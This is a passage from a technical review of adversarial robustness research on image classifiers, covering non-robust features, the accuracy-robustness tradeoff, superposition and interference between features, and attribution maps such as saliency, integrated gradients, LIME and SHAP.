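Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes that follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier returns the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the directions vary independently, it weights each one in proportion to the difference in means divided by the variance. Suppose that the class means are $\pm1$ in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and $\pm0.03$ in another, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first direction alone gives 84% accuracy and the second alone gives 99.87%, and the best classifier puts 300 times as much weight on the second. A shift of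 0.06 along the second direction reverses the answer. The boundary tilts towards a low-variance direction here without any overfitting. In this setting, adversarial training leaves the estimated means unchanged but treats the variances as larger and more equal than they are, which reduces the weight on the fragile direction.

### Ordinary training on a robust network's features

To test the claim on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They first trained a network adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. Let $g(x)$ be the activations in its last layer before the class scores. For each training image $x$, they took a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to solve

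$$\min_{z}\;\|g(z)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

They labeled the result with the label of $x$. Any leftover pattern from the second image that the robust network ignores has no systematic relation to this label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table shows accuracy on the original test images.

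| Training method and data | Clean | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

PGD attacks of up to 2,500 steps hardly changed the 48% figure. Ordinary training can therefore produce a partly robust network if the data favour robust features. But at the larger budget, the third network had less than a third of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, so changing the data did not replace adversarial training.

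### Learning to classify from wrong labels

The second experiment kept the non-robust features and made the visible content misleading. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and chose a wrong target class for each training image. They then altered each image with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign it the target class, and labeled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

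With random targets, the fresh network classified 63.3% of the clean images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned what cats look like from this dataset would label real cats as deer, yet the fresh network still classified 43.7% of the clean images correctly. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad animal classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% in the stricter version.

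If the perturbations had exploited only one network's quirks, another network could not have learned from them to recognise real deer. The result also suggests that adversarial examples transfer between models because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the dataset with next-class labels. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that, after normal training, were fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

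### The Distill debate

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters reimplemented the relabelling experiment and reproduced the effect. Most of the remaining disagreement was about how to interpret it.

The perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. With random targets, visible features start out unrelated to the new labels, and the attack can push them slightly towards the target class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the random-target dataset using only ten provably robust features, and it classified 23.5% of the clean test images correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. Ilyas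 and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so the leak may account for a larger part of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. The same test on the next-class dataset gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so that dataset's overall result of 43.7%, although lower, is better evidence for non-robust features.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations. He trained a network briefly, had it label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace regards this and the relabelling experiment as forms of distillation, in which a model's mistakes pass on information about the model. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and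 colleagues, 2019) that this information consists of features, and that the new network could not do well on real images unless those features were useful.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, supplied a case where nothing useful passes on. He changed the attack so that it fools one network $f$ while ten other networks $f_i$ keep giving the correct answer. The attack minimises

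$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

Nakkiran's attack, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, fooled the target network $f$ 98.6% of the time. It led a newly trained network to the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary PGD did so 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations, the new network classified only 2.5% of clean images correctly. It gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time because it had learned the visible content instead of the perturbations.

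He also built a problem in which no fragile pattern distinguishes the classes. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a network was trained on 10,000 such images until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after a single pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

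Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs from models will not be enough. They added that Nakkiran's examples support the link between useful features and transfer, because the examples don't fool other networks and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. These examples also count against a simple version of Wallace's explanation, because a new network cannot recover the original network's behaviour from them even though their labels match the original's answers.

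In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said that networks trained on the next-class dataset learn the non-robust patterns better than the visible ones, but Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD only partly supports this. The claim held for an L2 attack, where 33.2% of answers on clean images were correct and 27.3% followed the shifted labels. It did not hold for an L-infinity attack, where the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Which patterns the networks learn better evidently depends on the attack used to create the data.

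The formal definition held up less well in the debate than the experiments did. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because, for every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that takes the same values on all the data. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) described "contaminated" features, which combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition admits these features but argued that they cannot explain the next-class result. They reasoned that the attack would reverse only the useless part, and the fresh network would then learn the useful part with the wrong label.

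*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not. A successful attack is therefore not necessarily evidence of a useful pattern in the data.

### Do the patterns mean anything outside supervised training?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should help under more than one kind of training. They rebuilt the datasets matched to robust and ordinary networks, and used each to train models by supervised learning and by three methods that need no labels, which match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with normal images. Each dataset's score was its worst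 result over the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features reached 0.645 under supervised learning but only 0.074 under the image-matching method.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between models trained in different ways. This narrows Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer but does not refute their main claim, which was about predicting the label. Encoding a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting labels helps little in a method that never uses them.

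In the same paper, Li and colleagues question whether training on the robust dataset alone provides general robustness. Under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, one network trained on such data kept about 19% accuracy, close to the 21.85% in the original experiment. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the worst of the four training methods left only 0.23%. That budget allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.87, so the second test is harder as well as different. Li and colleagues are right that the data alone do not provide general robustness, but the original, narrower result roughly holds.

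*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images, where a noise-like pattern could help a diagnosis on one set of scans and still be easy to reverse. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data in which the non-robust features are known in advance, and finds that adversarial training drops exactly those features. The paper also notes that the theory does not explain how networks represent such features, which accounts based on superposition (packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions) try to explain.

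### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

If some useful patterns are fragile, a model that stops using them should lose some clean accuracy. In the first table above, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that this loss may be unavoidable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that it is avoidable for standard image datasets.

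Their argument starts with distributions that are $r$-separated, meaning that any two inputs from different classes lie at least $2r$ apart. For such data, a classifier can assign each input to the class containing the nearest possible example. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. This classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to any perturbation smaller than $r$.

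Yang and colleagues then measured L-infinity distances in four datasets. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and its figures in the table omit three training images that were duplicates or very noisy.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to another class's training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
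| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Apart from a few duplicates and noisy images, images from different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, as the argument requires. In the Tsipras model, by contrast, the classes overlap because normal distributions extend without limit. Its theorem also requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the class means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

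The measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. An L-infinity distance of 0.212 means only that two images differ by 54 of the 255 intensity steps in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values. A finite sample from the Tsipras model would easily pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, compared with a perturbation budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that distribution is both very accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Their classifier also needs the distance to every possible image of a class, which no training set provides.

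Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible, since small perturbations rarely change what people see. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle patterns that people ignore. They also acknowledge that a perfect robust classifier could exist for a dataset even if current models get part of their accuracy from such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues describe a toy problem where such a classifier exists but only adversarial training finds it.

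The harder problem in practice is learning such a classifier from limited data. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially until it correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but on test images it managed only 83.5% and 43.5%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for some methods. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. Ordinary training reached 93.8% on clean images, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained.

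*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise identifies generalisation as the main difficulty and stresses the amount of training data. According to Ilyas and colleagues, this is to be expected because discarding non-robust features leaves less information in each image. However, more data does not always prevent adversarial training from lowering clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when training images were scarce, but reduced it as their number grew. Adversarial training helps prevent overfitting when there are few images, but an ordinary network trained on many images can learn the fragile patterns reliably and use them to classify more accurately.

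Recent papers still disagree about how much accuracy robust models lose and whether the loss is necessary. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives simple examples in which robustness and accuracy conflict, and examines when to expect this. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) claims gains in both, but over other robust models, and beating those is easier than matching an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, but 94 of its 184 pairs use a figure from a related architecture because none had been published for the exact one. Its estimates for individual models are therefore uncertain.

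Non-robust features can also reduce accuracy on clean images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which these features mislead ordinary models and robust models are more accurate. The paper selected these images for that advantage, so robust models may still be less accurate on the test set as a whole.

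## Interference between features inside the network

Non-robust features are a weakness in the data, and the way a network stores features could add a second weakness. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, and an attacker can disturb one feature by changing others. Even a feature that is robust in the data could then become fragile inside the network.

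### How overlap enters a readout

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this packing superposition. The idea assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, the activation vector is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer reads feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$. With directions of unit length, this gives

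$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It is zero when all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ such directions. ResNet-18, a common image network, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers, so some of its class directions must overlap.

Ordinary inputs cause little interference because most features are absent from any one image, which leaves few terms in the sum. A network can also learn a negative bias that, combined with a ReLU (a unit that replaces negative values with zero), removes small amounts of interference. An attacker can overcome both protections by slightly changing many overlapping features at once, in a combination that natural images hardly ever contain.

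Suppose that five features share two dimensions, with unit directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.309. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.809. An attacker who raises the two neighbours of feature 1 by 0.1 and lowers the two opposite features by 0.1 changes its readout by

$$2(0.1)(0.309)+2(-0.1)(-0.809)\approx 0.22,$$

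without touching feature 1 itself. By raising feature 1 by 0.1 as well, the attacker can move the readout by 0.32, compared with 0.1 if every feature had its own dimension. The opposite features do most of the work here, and the attacker can lower them only if they are present in the input or can take negative values. Raising the two neighbours alone adds just 0.06.

For an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ and $M$ directions spread evenly through $d$ dimensions, the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon\sqrt{M/d}$. This is 1.58 times the shift without superposition for the pentagon, and 2.24 times for 100 features in 20 dimensions. Interference in one layer therefore strengthens an attack only moderately, so the effect probably has to build up over many layers to explain why tiny perturbations fool deep networks.

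### Changing superposition and robustness in a toy model

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the effect does build up, because features disturbed in one layer become inputs to the next. They also suggest that perturbations look like noise because the features an attacker changes have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Their experiments test the simpler claim that superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

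They used a version of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It compresses an input $x$ of 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and training minimises the squared error between $x'$ and $x$. The sparsity $S$ is the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. The rarer the features are, the less often they collide, and the more of them the model packs into its 20 units. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition by features per dimension,

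$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{20},$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared weights. A feature that the model represents has a column of length about one, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. The ratio would be 5 if the model represented all 100.

Gorton and Lewis first trained 30 models on data in which the probability that a feature was present ranged from 100% down to 10%. Their attack took one gradient step and could change the input by 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability increased with features per dimension, except for a dip where the model arranged its features in antipodal pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. They then repeated the experiment with the original attack from Elhage and colleagues, which calculates the worst perturbation for each output. With that attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability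 was about 0.99.

Changing the sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis expect this to work against their result, because sparse inputs leave fewer ReLUs open for an attack to pass through. Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing models at the same sparsity. They trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which made the models less vulnerable and left them with fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary model but only a few in the robust one.

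The robust models were often less vulnerable than their features per dimension would predict. Together with the dip for antipodal pairs, this suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. It is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that superposition is likely to generalise and that its link to adversarial examples may too, but that the geometry is much less certain to. Its evidence for superposition in real networks is that many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, as neurons in the toy models do.

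### Which features robust models drop

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses the same set-up to find which features adversarial training removes. It counts a feature as dropped if its column in $W$ is shorter than 0.01. At four sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones. The comparison covers only this range because the two kinds of model behave alike outside it, dropping most features at sparsities of 0.7 or below and keeping them all at 0.98 or above.

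The paper then made the features unequal, multiplying 30 of them by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. It treated the strong features as robust and the weak ones as non-robust. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, but adversarial training dropped the 70 weak ones at every level. The remaining 30 features still shared 20 dimensions, so adversarial training reduced superposition but did not eliminate it.

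The design makes this outcome very likely. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. Almost all of that length comes from the strong features, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Losing a weak feature also adds only about 1/900 as much squared error as losing a strong one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that adversarial training discards features that the attack can overwhelm. It does not test whether those features predict a label, because the model has no labels to predict. The paper also calls its definition of non-robust features an approximation.

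The paper also reports that the features the models dropped interfered more than those they kept. This finding is less certain than the count, because the formula as printed compares hidden units rather than features with one another.

### The direction of the best attack

A reconstruction task has no class for an attacker to change, so Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a toy classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains one or more numbers for every class, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest total. The researchers could recompute the correct label after every attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged.

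The network computes $h=W_e x$ in $m$ hidden dimensions and reads the score of class $c$ as $w_c\cdot h$. A perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes the gap between the scores of classes $k$ and $j$ by $\delta\cdot W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$. Under an L2 budget, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector it multiplies:

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

In the trained networks, the columns of $W_e$ for class $i$ nearly coincided with $w_i$. The best attack for changing the classification from class $j$ to class $k$ therefore changes the inputs for class $i$ in proportion to $w_i\cdot(w_k-w_j)$. If the class directions are at right angles, this is zero for every class except $j$ and $k$. In the pentagon, with classes numbered in order around the circle, an attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs for the five classes in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12,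 0 and −1.12, so it changes those for classes 3 and 5 more than those for classes 1 and 2.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A version with a ReLU at the output gave almost the same results. Attacks without access to gradients agreed less closely with the formula. With 90 classes, the similarity was 0.79 for a method that estimates gradients from small trial changes and 0.55 for Square Attack.

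The close match with PGD is weak evidence for superposition as a cause. The network is linear, so the formula is simply the worst case for a linear classifier, and PGD would follow it whether or not the directions overlapped. Varying the number of classes per dimension is a better test. Stevinson and colleagues report these robust accuracies for a budget of 0.2:

| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
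|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at several budgets produced no adversarial example. The figures for this case are still below 100%, so they must include other kinds of error. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary, since an attack will use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. The experiments support the sufficiency claim well for this toy task.

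### Interference and transfer

The formula depends only on dot products between directions, which stay the same when all of a network's internal directions rotate together. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attack, so an attacker could compute the perturbation on one and use it on the other.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs for pairs of classes were active together, transfer rose to 33%. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours were often active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.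 With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' arrangements rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the three kinds of data.

Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to networks learning the same non-robust features. In this toy task, all the networks use the same evidence for the same classes, yet transfer ranges from almost none to almost complete. Shared features are therefore not enough for transfer here, and the networks must also arrange them similarly. Both explanations can hold for images, because similar training data may give networks the same features and the same arrangement.

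Image classifiers trained from scratch developed similar arrangements of class directions in different runs, with "cat" close to "dog", for example. But when Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on millions of other images, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were evenly spaced in an order that changed from run to run. If the interference account is right, attacks should transfer less well between such networks, at least to the extent that the attacks depend on the final layer.

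### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across the patches over many layers. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions.

For each successful attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they compared two quantities across the other eight classes. The first was how much the perturbation changed each class score, estimated from the input gradient. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The second was the overlap $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$ for each class $c$, which depends only on the final weights. With a budget of 2/255, the correlation between the two quantities was 0.89 with 2 dimensions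 and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

Some of this decline would appear by chance. Both lists come from multiplying the same final weights by a vector, which is $w_t-w_s$ in one list and the attack's effect on the narrow layer in the other. If that effect pointed in a random direction that favoured $t$ over $s$, its average cosine with $w_t-w_s$ would be 0.64 in 2 dimensions and 0.26 in 10. The measured 0.89 is well above chance, but the trend is weaker evidence than it appears.

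Robust accuracy is a more direct test, and it hardly changed. As the layer widened from 2 to 10 dimensions, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved as the layer widened. The same figures show that removing most of the overlap in the final layer did not make the network robust. This does not refute the interference account, because earlier layers may still contain plenty of superposition. But the evidence that overlap makes attacks possible comes from the toy task, since the image experiments show only that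 overlap in the final layer shapes attacks.

A similar pattern appeared without the narrow layer. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that explained 95% of the variation in the network's activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can read class directions from a network's final weights, but they have no such list of features for its earlier layers. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders to learn those layers' features. They used ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and limited each autoencoder to 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. With the same limit, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

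Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as less superposition, since a crowded layer has more features to recover and more of them active at once. They say they can think of no other explanation, but each image might also activate fewer features in a robust network. If every image used only eight features, an autoencoder limited to eight per image could reconstruct the activations well however many features the network had overall. The description of the experiment also incorrectly gives the last stage of ResNet-18 2,048 dimensions instead of 512.

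They also counted the autoencoder features that were active in attacked images. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD images 351, which fits the idea that attacks exploit interference. One-step gradient-sign images activated only 128. One-step attacks also work on many ImageNet images, so an attack can apparently succeed without activating many extra features.

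Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders in a different way. They added up each feature's activation over many images and divided by the total for all features, which gives a share $p_i$ for feature $i$. The number of effective features $F$ and the amount of superposition $\psi$ in a layer of $N$ neurons are then

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac FN .$$

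The expression inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four features with equal shares give $F=4$, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because one feature accounts for most of the total. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry its features without interference. On this interpretation, a layer with $\psi$ above 1 must have some interference.

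In 100 toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. For real networks, Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons, because the count depends on the autoencoder. For example, with a weak penalty on activity, $F$ kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary. The measure also ignores the angles between features. Three equally active features in a layer of four neurons give $\psi=0.75$ whether their directions are at right angles or nearly parallel.

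### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, we might expect adversarial training to reduce it everywhere. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks ranging from a single hidden layer to ResNet-18, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing that are harder to classify than MNIST). They trained each network with PGD at increasing budgets and measured how $F$ changed.

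Whether the number of effective features rose or fell depended on the task and the size of the network. With two classes, it rose to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, generally more on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the width, the gains in the late layers disappeared.

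Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. A network with ample capacity for a simple task adds features that help defend it, while a network with scarce capacity drops some features. The trends support this description, but there is no independent way to calculate the ratio of task difficulty to capacity, so the description can't be used to predict where a new network will switch regimes. Some results don't fit it neatly. With three classes, moderate adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it, and the paper does not establish why.

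### Explaining the disagreement

Task and model size explain part of the disagreement, since Bereska and colleagues saw the effect change direction while using the same measure. Their pattern also fits the other experiments. Gorton and Lewis's toy models have to fit 100 features into 20 units, so capacity is scarce by design. ResNet-18 has to separate 1,000 classes on ImageNet but only ten on CIFAR-10, so adversarial training could reduce superposition on ImageNet and increase it on CIFAR-10.

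The choice of measure may account for some of the rest. Gorton and Lewis measure how well a few features can reconstruct each image's activations, whereas $F$ measures how evenly the network uses its features over the whole dataset. Suppose each image activated one feature, and 1,000 features were used equally often across the dataset. A good autoencoder would have almost no error, which suggests little superposition on the first measure, while $F$ would be 1,000. If adversarial training reduced the number of features active in each image but increased their variety across images, the two measures would move in opposite directions on the same network. Applying both measures to both sets of ResNet-18 models would show how much of the conflict comes from this difference.

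Bereska and colleagues say that their results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do rule out the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition, at least as $F$ measures it. But a network could gain features while arranging them so that the harmful overlaps shrink, and $F$ would not detect the improvement. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 experiment can't show that changing superposition would change robustness, because they changed robustness and then measured superposition.

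A decisive experiment would directly change how much features overlap in a real network and then measure the network's robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing this. Bereska and colleagues suggest changing the architecture to limit superposition, for instance by using a different type of hidden unit. The experiment would need two image classifiers with the same training data and similar clean accuracy, only one of them trained with a penalty on overlapping feature directions in every layer. Both would have to keep the same features, including the non-robust ones, because the penalty might otherwise improve robustness by removing fragile patterns. The tests should include query attacks in case the penalty only masks the gradients.

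If interference is a major cause, fooling the classifier with less overlap should take clearly larger perturbations, and fooling a third classifier with added overlap should take smaller ones. If all three are equally easy to fool, the fragile patterns in the data are the more likely cause.

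## What input gradients and attribution maps show

Researchers need access to a network's layers to look for overlapping features. Attribution maps require much less access, and some require only the model's outputs. The simplest map is the input gradient, which is also the direction an attacker follows. It shows how sensitive the model is near one input, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model relies on. An attacker can also change a map without changing the model's answer.

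### Computing a map

A gradient map, or saliency map, scores each input value by the size of the derivative of the class score:

$$E_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)_c}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

An input gradient measures how a tiny change in a feature would affect the model's score, which can differ from how much the feature's current value contributes to that score. Suppose the score is $f(x)=\min(x,1)$, which rises with a single feature $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, but setting the feature to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

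Integrated gradients deal with this saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x^0$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$E_i(x)=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x^0+\beta(x-x^0)\big)_c}{\partial x_i}\,d\beta .$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the feature's score is $2\times0.5=1$. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always scores zero, even if its darkness helped the model identify the object.

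LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) don't need gradients. They alter or remove parts of the input, record the model's answers and fit a simple linear model to them. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, describe both methods with the same linear model and objective:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^M\phi_i z_i,\qquad \min_g\;\sum_z\pi(z)\big[f(z)-g(z)\big]^2+\Omega(g).$$

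Here $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if absent, $f(z)$ is the model's output for the altered input, and $\phi_i$ is the score of part $i$. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original, using $\pi=\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the two inputs and $\sigma$ is a chosen width. Its penalty $\Omega$ counts the non-zero scores, which keeps the explanation short.

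SHAP has no such penalty and uses the weights

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of parts present. With these weights, the scores equal the Shapley values of game theory. A part's Shapley value is the change in output when that part is added, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose that a model outputs 0 with neither of two parts, 0.2 with only A, 0.4 with only B and 1 with both. Adding A contributes 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4. By the same calculation, B scores 0.6.

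Grad-CAM, another common method for images, uses a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, sums the weighted channels and keeps the positive values. The result is a coarse heat map of the image.

### From the gradient to an estimate of fragility

The gradient-sign attack and PGD follow the gradient of the loss. With two classes, this is a multiple of the gradient of the margin, so the attack and the explanation are based on the same direction. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) notes that people in computer vision tend not to look at raw input gradients because they are noisy, although many attacks use those gradients. A noisy map may therefore accurately show that a model is fragile because its score responds to faint changes in many scattered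 pixels.

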